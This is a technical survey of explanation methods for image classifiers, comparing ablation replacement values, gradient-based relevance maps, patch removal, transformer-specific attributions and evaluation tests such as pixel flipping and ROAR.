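Even the sign of a component's measured influence depends on the value chosen to replace its activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, calls zero arbitrary because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. Zero is easier to defend for a filter that outputs zero whenever its pattern is absent, as in the GoogLeNet experiments on conductance.

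Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, compared replacements on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. MambaVision is a classifier that alternates attention with another way of mixing information between parts of the picture. In the smallest model, replacing the output of one mixing block with its average lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. As a control, they added a change of exactly the same size to the block's output, but with the change's numbers shuffled. This lowered accuracy by nearly as much, so most of the loss came from disturbing the network at that point, regardless of what the block had computed. Similarly, covering a patch with a grey square can lower a prediction because of the grey itself.

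Comparing real replacement with the shuffled control can show when content matters. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, real replacement was up to 4.2 points worse than the shuffled change. The comparison can also mislead. In that network's first layer, 10.1 points were lost with the shuffled change and only 1.4 with the real one. Shuffling puts large values in places that normally hold small ones, and some networks perform badly as a result.

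Substituting values from another picture did more damage than substituting the average in seven of the smallest model's twelve blocks, and less in none. This is because the difference between two unrelated pictures has twice the variance of one picture's distance from the average, which makes the disturbance about √2 times as large. The choice of replacement affected the size of the effect but hardly changed the ranking of the blocks, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two.

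The choice of replacement value matters far more when an experiment keeps a small circuit and replaces everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which examines transformers in general terms, reports that the same circuits preserved the prediction in 33 percent of cases when zeros replaced the rest, and in 3 percent when values from another input did. The rate is higher with zeros because they also remove the components that were working against the prediction. A circuit may therefore pass the test with zeros because those components are missing.

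Redundancy between components can affect the result more than the choice of replacement value. Removing all six attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision together caused a drop of 20.6 points, seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffled changes of the same size had a far smaller effect. When only one block was removed, the others compensated, as with the two zebras' heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for such backups in GPT-2 small, a language model. Ranking components by removing them one at a time scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.75 with averages and 0.69 with values from other inputs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by their effect after others had already been removed scored between 0.94 and 0.97, whichever replacement was used.

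## What gradients measure and what patch removal measures

Neuron conductance adds up derivatives, and the relevance maps that take the least computation are made almost entirely from them. The derivative of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter and all the others stay the same. The gradient is the set of these derivatives for all the pixels. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the whole gradient in one pass backwards from the score through the layers.

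### Five maps made from derivatives

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed the sensitivity map. They start from a linear score, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A network's score isn't linear, but close to one particular picture **x**₀ it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives:

$$S_c(\mathbf{x}) \approx \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b, \qquad \mathbf{w} = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial \mathbf{x}}\right|_{\mathbf{x}_0}, \qquad M_i = \max_{\text{colour}} \left| w_{i,\text{colour}} \right|$$

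The map M marks the pixels where the smallest change has the largest effect on the score. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to draw boxes around objects although they had trained their network only on image labels. In a 2013 competition that allowed five guesses per picture, their method failed on 46.4 percent of the test pictures, compared with 29.9 percent for the winning entry, which was not limited to labels.

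Gradient times input estimates how much a pixel contributed to the score, instead of how sensitive the score is to it:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with an example of two investments. An investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and in ten years will have 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ dollars, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts invested. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment, but the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000.

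Multiplying the derivatives by the pixel values has side effects. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if the software encodes black as 0, a black ball on a white background can never appear in the map. Edges in the photograph can also produce edges in the map when the derivatives have none.

Integrated gradients gives credit for evidence even where the score has stopped rising. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the derivative along the straight path from the baseline **x**′ to the picture:

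$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses the example of the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so a sensitivity map and gradient times input both give 0. Along the path from the baseline x = 0 to x = 2, the derivative averages 0.5, so integrated gradients gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full increase in the output. For an image, the integrated gradients scores of all pixels always add up to the difference between the outputs for the picture and the baseline. But if the baseline is black, a black pixel still gets a score of 0.

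SmoothGrad reduces the speckle in sensitivity maps by averaging them over n noisy copies of the picture:

$$\hat{M}_c(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial \mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_s), \qquad \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_s \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckle comes from derivatives that fluctuate over tiny distances. When they added noise too faint for a person to see, one pixel's derivatives changed considerably. They recommend averaging over about 50 noisy copies of the image, with noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values. SmoothGrad helps with flat regions only if the noise reaches beyond them. In the example at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the average derivative from 0 to just 0.02.

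The noise SmoothGrad adds can also push pixels outside the valid colour range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the speckle left in SmoothGrad's maps to these invalid values, and puts their share at up to 12.6 percent.

Grad-CAM shows roughly where the evidence for a class lies. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the gradients that reach the last convolutional layer instead of those that reach the pixels:

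$$L_c = \max\left(0, \sum_k a_k A^k\right), \qquad a_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here A^k is the k-th feature map of that layer and Z is the number of positions in the map. In a ResNet-50, that layer has 7 by 7 positions, so each value covers a 32 by 32 pixel square of a 224 by 224 picture. Taking the maximum with zero discards all evidence against the class.

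### From a derivative to a removed patch

A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, connects these maps to patch removal. Let **x**_w be the actual patch, and let **m**_w and Σ_w be the mean and covariance of its possible fillings, given the neighbouring pixels. Expanding the class score around the original picture and averaging over the fillings **X**_w gives

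$$S_c(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbb{E}\left[S_c(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus w}, \mathbf{X}_w)\right] \approx \mathbf{g}_w^{\top}(\mathbf{x}_w - \mathbf{m}_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mathbf{x}_w - \mathbf{m}_w)^{\top} H_w (\mathbf{x}_w - \mathbf{m}_w) + \mathrm{tr}(H_w \Sigma_w)\right]$$

where **g**_w is the gradient within the patch, H_w is the matrix of second derivatives, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix.

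To first order, removing a patch measures the gradient times the gap between the actual patch and the patch expected from its neighbours. This first-order term is exact for a linear score, and it is the rule that Blücher and colleagues derived for linear functions. The second-order term corrects for curvature. Part of it comes from the gap and part from the variation among fillings, so a patch can have a nonzero score even if it looks exactly as expected.

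Suppose S = x² for a single pixel with x = 1, and the fillings have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.1. The derivative is 2 and the gap between the pixel and the mean filling is 0.8, so the first term is 1.6. The curvature term subtracts 0.64 for the gap and 0.10 for the variance, which leaves 0.86. Direct calculation gives the same result: the average of x² over the fillings is 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14, and 1 − 0.14 = 0.86.

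The same expansion works for weight of evidence, using the derivatives of the log-odds. Prediction difference analysis averages the probabilities before taking logarithms, which adds another second-order correction.

In a network such as VGG, the class score consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the curvature term vanishes. The first-order estimate then differs from the actual result of removal only because of kinks between the original patch and its fillings, which cannot be detected from derivatives at the original picture.

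Ancona and colleagues give an exact version of the link for replacing one pixel with zero:

$$S_c(\mathbf{x}) - S_c(\mathbf{x}_{[x_i = 0]}) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\left(\mathbf{x}_{[x_i \to \alpha x_i]}\right) d\alpha$$

Single-pixel occlusion and integrated gradients with a black baseline both multiply a pixel's value by an average derivative. Occlusion averages the derivative as that pixel alone fades in from black, while integrated gradients averages it as the whole picture does. In one of Ancona and colleagues' examples, a handwritten 0, integrated gradients highlighted the empty space in the middle and occlusion did not. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels, occlusion's choices had more effect at first, but integrated gradients' choices had more after about 20 pixels, since the pixels in the middle of a 0 matter as a group but hardly matter individually.

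### When the two agree

Patch removal gives a similar result to multiplying the gradient by the difference between the original patch and its filling if that difference is small or the score is nearly linear between the two. The table shows four invented cases for one pixel with values from 0 to 1. For simplicity, the fill-in model always inserts the expected value.

| Case | Score | Actual value | Expected value | Derivative | Derivative × gap | Fall after removal |
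|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 2x | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Predictable pixel | 10x | 0.52 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Saturation | min(2x, 1) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Steep only near the actual value | max(0, 10x − 8) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

A sensitivity map contains only the derivative, so it gives the predictable pixel five times the value of the pixel with the linear score, although removing the predictable pixel has half the effect. In the saturated case the map is blank, even though removal lowers the output by 0.8. Removal loses this advantage when another region supplies the same evidence, as with the two zebras, and Gu and Tresp note that saturation can make both kinds of method fail.

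The two methods differ more for larger patches, because the fillings differ more from the original and many pixels change at once. For a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, H_w has 300 rows and 300 columns, and most of its entries describe how two different values in the patch jointly affect the score, an effect the gradient does not include.

### Pixels that vary together

A gradient describes how the network's output would change if one pixel changed alone, which almost never happens in photographs. Suppose again that two neighbouring pixels each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and compare the functions x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. All the derivatives have magnitude 1, so the two sensitivity maps are identical. Across real photographs, however, x₁ + x₂ has a standard deviation of 1.97 and x₁ − x₂ has one of only 0.32. Neighbouring pixels rarely differ much, so a network that computes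 their difference is sensitive to a pattern that rarely occurs.

Averaging the gradient over a patch doesn't help. The average absolute derivative is 1 for both functions. The average signed derivative is 1 for the sum and 0 for the difference, but these values would stay the same if the correlation were −0.95, even though the two functions' standard deviations would swap. An average of derivatives at one picture contains no information about how pixels vary together, and SmoothGrad's noise doesn't add any, because it changes every pixel independently.

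The first-order formula includes this information through the expected patch **m**_w. One could therefore compute the gradient, multiply it by the gap and add up the products in each window. This would require a fill-in model but only one backward pass. Zhou and Kainz tried a derivative-based estimate of this kind in 2018 and found its maps too noisy.

### What the sign of a gradient means

A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel would raise the class score. It does not establish whether the pixel's current value is evidence for the class. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient, because brightening it would make it blend in, while a white ball on a dark background would have a positive one.

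Multiplying by the gap resolves the contradiction. In a simple example, a patch covers the whole ball, and pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white.

| Picture | Derivative | Actual value | Expected from the background | Derivative × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark ball, bright background | −2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| White ball, dark background | 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Both balls are equally strong evidence for the class. Gradient times input gives −0.2 for the dark ball and 1.8 for the white one, because it measures each ball's difference from black instead of from the background.

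A gradient's sign is easier to interpret when the object always has the same colour. Handwritten digits in MNIST are white on black, so a positive gradient suggests support for the class. For ImageNet photographs, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps by using the gradients' absolute values. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input are meant to give signs that show evidence for or against the class, but Ancona and colleagues found that on Inception-v3, a large network, these signs often didn't match the effect of removing pixels.

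### The comparisons of 2016 and 2017

In 2016, Zintgraf and colleagues marked the 5 percent of pixels, about 2,500 per picture, with the largest absolute influence on AlexNet's score for its top-ranked class. These pixels lay mainly on the object when influence was measured with the sensitivity map, and along the object's outlines when it was measured by conditional removal of single pixels (k = 1 and l = 5).

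The gap in the first-order formula is small in smooth areas and large at outlines, which explains most of this contrast. The outlines therefore don't show that AlexNet recognises objects by their contours. The comparison also used the smallest possible patch, and the usual 10 by 10 window would have blurred the outlines.

The appendix of the 2017 paper compares sensitivity maps and prediction difference maps more broadly, on 34 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. The random choice matters because Zintgraf and colleagues had hand-picked the pictures in the main text to show a range of behaviour. Both maps explain the correct class, even where the classifier ranked another class higher. The sensitivity maps use absolute values and so have only shades of red, while the prediction difference maps also mark evidence against the class in blue. The blue is useful where the classifier was wrong,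 as with a photograph of a scuba diver for which it ranked "teapot" above the correct class.

These pictures clearly show that the methods differ, but Zintgraf and colleagues did not test either map against the classifier's behaviour, so we can't tell from the pictures which map is more accurate.

### One backward pass or many forward passes

A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so computing a sensitivity map takes about as long as running the classifier three times. The sliding window with ten fillings needs 462,250 runs, about 150,000 times as many.

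| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity map, gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1, only as far as the last convolutional layer |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 50 | 50 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 |
| Patch removal, steps of 1 pixel | 462,250 | None |

Some removal methods are faster than this. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, *Playing the Network Backward* reports 0.02 seconds for a gradient, 1.12 seconds for SmoothGrad and 6.71 seconds for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by removing random sets of 80 superpixels.

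Patch removal requires only the classifier's outputs, so it works even on a commercial service that keeps its network secret. The same runs also give maps for all the classes, whereas the gradient needs a separate backward pass for each one. Patch removal takes about 150,000 times as much computation as the gradient for one class, but only a few hundred times as much for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

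### A classifier of brain scans

The contrast is clearest with a linear classifier, which Zintgraf and colleagues used for their medical example. They had brain scans of 100 patients with HIV and 70 healthy people from the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam. Each scan measures fractional anisotropy, which tends to fall where tissue has microscopic damage, at 902,629 points called voxels. They trained a logistic regression on 12 slices of each scan, using 70 people from each group. It classified 69.3 percent of the scans correctly in cross-validation, where guessing would give 50 percent.

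In logistic regression, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the voxels:

$$\ln \mathrm{odds}(\mathrm{HIV} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b, \qquad \frac{\partial \ln \mathrm{odds}}{\partial \mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{w}$$

The gradient is the weight vector **w**, which is the same for every patient. Researchers often plot these weights to show which parts of the brain matter, but the plot can't show why the classifier assigned a particular patient to the HIV group.

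Patch removal gives each patient a separate map. Because the log-odds are linear, the first-order term gives the full contribution, apart from the small effect of averaging probabilities. Suppose a voxel has a weight of −2. In one patient its value is 0.3, but the value predicted from its neighbours is 0.5, so its contribution is −2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = 0.4, or 0.58 bits of evidence for HIV. In another patient the actual and predicted values are both 0.5, so the contribution is zero, although the gradient is −2 in both patients.

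Zintgraf and colleagues removed cubes with k = 3 and l = 7, which took about half an hour per scan on an ordinary processor. They found the weights considerably noisier than the removal maps, with the relevant voxels more scattered. Some of that difference must come from smoothing, because each voxel's removal score is an average over the 27 overlapping cubes that contain it. This spreads the effect of one voxel over 125 voxels, and the weights were not smoothed in the same way. It would also have been worth testing a simpler method, which multiplies each weight by the difference between the patient's voxel and the same voxel in the average scan. This gives a map for each patient without any sampling, and its values add up exactly to the patient's difference in log-odds from the average scan.

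This simpler map would also show widespread damage, which conditional removal can miss. If a whole region has a value of 0.3 instead of a healthy 0.5, the neighbours of any small cube are also low, and the fill-in model will predict about 0.3. The region then gets a score near zero, although all its voxels move the classifier's output towards HIV.

Weights and removal scores can also both be large for a voxel that has nothing to do with the disease. Suppose one voxel contains a sign of disease plus noise from the scanner, and a second contains only the same noise. A good classifier subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so the second voxel gets a large weight and often a large removal score. Both maps would correctly show that the classifier uses the second voxel, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the disease affects that part of the brain.

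Zintgraf and colleagues "claim no medical validity" for these results, which they present only to demonstrate the method. No medical experts assessed the maps, and they write that clinical use would require a better classifier.

### Explanations for vision transformers

Some recent work on vision transformers aims to improve the backward pass. *Playing the Network Backward* places gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation in a single framework, in which weight flows from the output to the pixels along many routes. For relevance propagation, a temperature setting controls how evenly each unit divides its weight among the units that feed it. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight follows the strongest routes.

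On ViT-B/16, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered the share of relevance on the object from 0.72 to 0.46, although the network and its predictions did not change. How tightly a map fits the object can thus depend on a setting that is not part of the classifier. The settings whose maps fitted the object best also did worse than ordinary relevance propagation in tests that removed the highest-ranked pixels.

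The other direction is to build a transformer whose score is already a sum over patches. In an ordinary vision transformer, attention mixes information between patches at every layer, so no such sum exists. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, prevent the mixing in their Hindered Transformer, or HiT. Its patch tokens never receive information from each other. At each layer a separate class token collects a weighted sum from them, and no later step transforms what it has collected. The class score is therefore

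$$S_c = \sum_{l} \sum_{v} \mathbf{u}_c^{\top}\, \mathbf{t}_{l,v}$$

where **t**_{l,v} is what patch v adds to the class token at layer l, including an equal share of the constant terms, and **u**_c contains the final weights for class c. Adding up a patch's terms over all the layers gives its relevance without a backward pass or a fill-in model.

The design that gives HiT its built-in maps also lowers its accuracy. HiT classifies 75.0 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 83.6 percent for DeiT3-B, an ordinary transformer of similar design. HiT merges neighbouring tokens in groups of four, and without this step its accuracy drops to 71.5 percent. Merging makes the map coarser, because credit is divided equally among the four tokens. When Jeanneret and colleagues replaced the merging step in a smaller model with a convolution, accuracy rose from 65.6 to 75.9 percent, but the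 convolution mixes information between patches again. Grad-CAM applied to HiT did worse than the built-in maps in tests that add or remove the highest-ranked patches.

Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, keep the ordinary attention layers and only change the last step. Their medical classifier computes the score from the final patch tokens **e**_i:

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathbf{w}_c^{\top} \mathbf{e}_i$$

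The weights α_i add up to one, and a penalty during training concentrates them on a few patches. The model was more accurate than an ordinary transformer on four sets of medical images. On chest X-rays from a COVID dataset, for example, it reached 95.5 percent, compared with 92.9 percent for the ordinary transformer.

The terms of such a sum add up to the class score, but they are not removal scores. Suppose there are two patches, each with a weight of 0.5, and **w**_c·**e** is 4 for the first and 2 for the second. The patches contribute 2 and 1, so the score is 3. If the second patch is removed, the first gets all the weight and the score rises to 4. The second patch therefore has a contribution of 1 but a removal score of −1. The same can happen in HiT, because its attention weights also add up to one.

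Another difficulty with SAP-ViT is that the patch at an important token's position isn't necessarily important, because attention has mixed the patches by the last layer. Zhang and colleagues train a second network to estimate what each important token has taken from its surroundings, then look for input patches that resemble the estimate. They describe the result as approximate and not causal.

This step has two weaknesses. Part of the training pulls the estimate towards the token's own input patch, so the map may favour patches that merely look like it. This step also selects important tokens using only the weights α_i, which don't depend on the class, so the final map is the same for "pneumonia" and "normal" and can't separate evidence for a diagnosis from evidence against it.

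Like Zintgraf and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the highlighted regions are clinically correct. On a second set of chest X-rays, for pneumonia, LIME and Grad-CAM ranked the important regions better than SAP-ViT did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that signs of pneumonia can spread over much of the lung, and that a model trained to rely on a few patches may neglect some of these signs.

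## Testing whether a map reflects the classifier

Nobody has a correct relevance map to check the others against. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), if we knew which pixels mattered to a network, we wouldn't need to estimate their importance. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly, usually by checking whether a map predicts how the classifier's output changes when they remove parts of the image.

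### Pixel flipping in both orders

A pixel-flipping test removes patches one at a time in the order a map ranks them, fills each gap, and records the probability of the class the classifier originally chose. With a good map, removing the most relevant patches first makes the probability fall quickly, while removing the least relevant first should leave it high until near the end. The table shows invented results for a picture with four patches.

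| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Least relevant first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.700 |

The horizontal axis of each curve runs from 0 (nothing removed) to 1 (everything removed). The gap between the two areas is 0.375, and a larger gap is better. A random ranking has an average gap of zero, because reversing a random order gives another random order.

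The deletion test mentioned earlier is the most-relevant-first version, and it shows whether the classifier needs the top-ranked patches. The insertion test restores patches from the highest-ranked down, so it goes through the same pictures as the least-relevant-first version in reverse. Both of these show whether the top-ranked patches are enough on their own.

### Forty versions of one test

A pixel-flipping test requires a fill-in model, a patch size and a classifier, and each choice affects the result. Blücher and colleagues (2024) combined five fill-in models, four numbers of superpixels (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 set-ups. They used each set-up to rank several gradient-based maps, layer-wise relevance propagation and a random map on 100 randomly selected ImageNet photographs.

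The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the methods when removal began with the most relevant superpixels, and 23 when it began with the least relevant. In one comparison of three methods that filled the gaps with pieces of training photographs, integrated gradients came first when removal began with the most relevant superpixels and last when it began with the least relevant. With diffusion filling, these two results swapped. A researcher could probably find a reasonable set-up that favours any particular method.

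Ranking the methods by the gap between the two curves left only 7 rankings, which differed only among neighbouring and low-ranked methods. To see why the gap is more stable, let R be the area under the curve for a random removal order, the same R that measures the reliability of a fill-in model. Then

$$A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}} = (A_{\text{least}} - R) + (R - A_{\text{most}})$$

where the two areas on the left are for the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first orders. The first bracket can't exceed 1 − R and the second can't exceed R. If the filling disturbs the classifier so much that R is 0.1, even a perfect map can beat a random one by only 0.1 when the most relevant patches go first. The least-relevant-first order then has much more room to separate good maps from bad ones. With a very good filling the reverse is true. The combined score can reach 1 in either case.

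The combined scores also varied less across the 40 set-ups. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the standard deviation was 0.02 for the combined score, compared with 0.10 and 0.11 for the two orders scored separately. Consistent results could still be wrong, since all 40 set-ups could share the same bias.

### How removal compares with gradients

Blücher and colleagues then used the combined score to compare more methods on the standard ResNet-50, with 25 superpixels and classical inpainting. They included ArchAttribute, which keeps one superpixel at a time and fills in the rest. The last column of the table shows how far each curve lay below the random one in a second test, which used diffusion filling and only the most-relevant-first order.

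| Method | Combined score, classical inpainting | Most relevant first, diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.40 to 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.22 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| PredDiff | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Sensitivity map with noise averaging | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Sensitivity map | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| ArchAttribute | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 | 0.02 |

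Removing one superpixel at a time, as PredDiff does, beat the plain gradient methods but not layer-wise relevance propagation. The 0.02 difference between PredDiff and layer-wise relevance propagation has no error bars, so the two may well be tied. But layer-wise relevance propagation needs only one backward pass, while PredDiff needs on the order of 100 classifier runs per superpixel, or about 2,500 for this test. The main remaining argument for single-patch removal is that it doesn't require access to the network's internals.

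These results don't directly apply to the sliding window of Zintgraf and colleagues. With 25 superpixels, each covers about 2,000 pixels, twenty times the area of a 10 by 10 window. The test also averaged each pixel-level map within the superpixels, so fine detail in a gradient map couldn't improve its score.

### The test has to fill gaps too

Pixel flipping is a partly circular test for methods that remove patches. Suppose a map ranks patch A first because removing A alone lowers the prediction most. If the test uses the same fill-in model, its first step also removes A alone, so it finds the same fall, the largest for any single patch. We learn something new only from the later steps, which remove several patches together.

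Blücher and colleagues measured how much it helps to use the same fill-in model for the explanation and the test. They computed Shapley values with four fill-in models and tested each set with all four. In three of the four tests, the values computed with the same fill-in model as the test had the best combined score, and in the other they came second by 0.0015. Using a different model lowered the score by up to 0.072.

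Shapley values did well even without this advantage, since their lowest score, 0.40, came from a test with a different fill-in model. PredDiff had the advantage and still scored slightly below layer-wise relevance propagation. In the diffusion test, where no method shared the test's fill-in model, layer-wise relevance propagation was level with Shapley values, and PredDiff was level with the noise-averaged sensitivity map. Some of the removal methods' lead therefore probably came from sharing a fill-in model with the test, though the filling may not explain the whole change, because the diffusion test used only one order.

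Using a different fill-in model reduces the circularity but doesn't eliminate it, because the test still defines relevance as the effect of removal. So a sensitivity map can score badly on the test even if every derivative is correct.

### Retraining on damaged pictures

Hooker and colleagues tried to separate the effect of losing information from the classifier's reaction to strange-looking pictures. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test picture with the average colour. It then trains new networks from scratch on these pictures, five for each combination of mapping method and share of pixels removed. A better map should reduce the new networks' accuracy more.

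A ResNet-50 trained on intact ImageNet photographs classified 76.7 percent of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5 percent when a random 90 percent of the pixels were replaced. Networks retrained on the damaged photographs reached 63.5 percent, so more than four fifths of the original fall occurred because the first network had not been trained on such pictures. In the retraining test, the basic gradient maps did no better than random rankings of the pixels. Averaging the squared maps of noisy copies of a photograph, or taking the variance of those maps, did much better.

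But retraining produces a different classifier, which can learn to use the remaining pixels. Hooker and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy still shows that the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed pixels may have been irrelevant, or the remaining ones may carry the same information.

They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which four were informative, by removing the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until they started removing the informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gives a terrible ranking a good score. However, all 16 features share the same noise, and a good model uses the uninformative ones to cancel it, as with the voxel in the brain scans that contained only scanner noise. The original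 model probably depended on those features, and if so, the test without retraining was at least partly right.

The dependence between neighbouring pixels also biases ROAR. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of the pixels from each photograph in a set of bird images. Retrained networks reached 71 percent accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28 percent when they formed one rectangle. Scattered pixels are easy to infer from their neighbours, so ROAR favours maps whose high scores form solid blocks, regardless of which pixels the classifier uses.

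Blurring a finished map can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. In ROAD, a variant that fills in the removed pixels differently, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81. Sliding a window over the image also blurs the resulting map, so a good retraining score for such a map should be compared with the score of a sensitivity map blurred to the same degree before it counts in the map's favour.

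In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues identified another fault. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves those with negative scores in place, and these may lie on the object. In the cockatoo photograph, this would remove the face but leave the body, so a retrained network could learn to recognise cockatoos by their bodies. Cai and colleagues instead keep the highest-ranked pixels and retrain only the network's last layer, with a tenth of the training pictures and a tenth as many passes through them. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They produce a second curve by removing the pixels with the largest scores of either sign, then measure the area between the two curves.

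On a ResNet-50, this area was 21.5 for integrated gradients, 30.1 for integrated gradients with noise averaging and 2.8 for sensitivity maps. In the pixel-flipping test, by contrast, sensitivity maps did slightly better than integrated gradients, and noise averaging lowered the score of integrated gradients from 0.23 to 0.12. Cai and colleagues take the success of integrated gradients as support for their test because in theory it should do best, but this is a weak argument when the test is meant to check the theory. They also fill removed pixels with the baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may give it the same kind of advantage as a shared fill-in model.

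### Pictures with known parts

An experimenter can remove part of an object from a computer-generated picture without having to fill a gap. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth generated 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They remove the beak by rendering the same scene without it. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a beakless bird is not an unusual input for the classifier.

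The test removed each part in turn, recorded the change in the class score, and compared the ranking of these changes with the map's ranking. None of the 24 combinations of network and explanation method did well on this measure. The methods tended to find the important parts but did not reliably identify which mattered most. How the methods ranked against each other also changed from one network to another.

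*FunnyBirds* solves the problem of unrealistic fillings but not that of redundant evidence, because its reference scores are themselves the effects of removing one part at a time. If a beak and a tail are each enough to identify a species, both get a low reference score, and a map that credits both will appear wrong. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that scoring parts this way treats them as if the network processed them separately.

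*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) draws six kinds of geometric shape on complex backgrounds, with the same mix of backgrounds for every class. The background therefore can't predict the class, so the test counts any relevance assigned to the background as an error. But a network may still use the background to interpret the shape, for example to correct for brightness.

### Backgrounds whose pixels predict each other

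Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built a test around this possibility in *XAI-TRIS*. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped or L-shaped figures made of four blocks. The background is either independent noise for each pixel, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other, or an ImageNet photograph. With smoothed noise, a pixel beside the figure carries information about the background underneath the figure, and a classifier can subtract that background to make the figure stand out more clearly. Statisticians call such a pixel a suppressor variable.

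Suppose pixel x₁ contains signal plus noise, x₂ contains only the same noise, and the classifier computes x₁ − x₂. Signal and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the signal is 1 and the noise is −1, then x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 and the output is 1. Marginal removal gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, so all the credit goes to the pixel with no signal. Conditional removal, which models the dependence between the pixels, gives both a score of 1. That is an improvement here, but x₂ still gets half of the credit.

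Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods on three kinds of classifier and measured, among other things, the share of relevance that fell on the figure. Most methods did worse with smoothed backgrounds than with independent noise. When the figures could move and rotate, a simple edge filter that ignores the classifier beat nearly all the methods on smoothed backgrounds. An edge filter is unusually well suited to figures with fairly sharp edges on a smooth background, but an explanation method should still be able to beat it.

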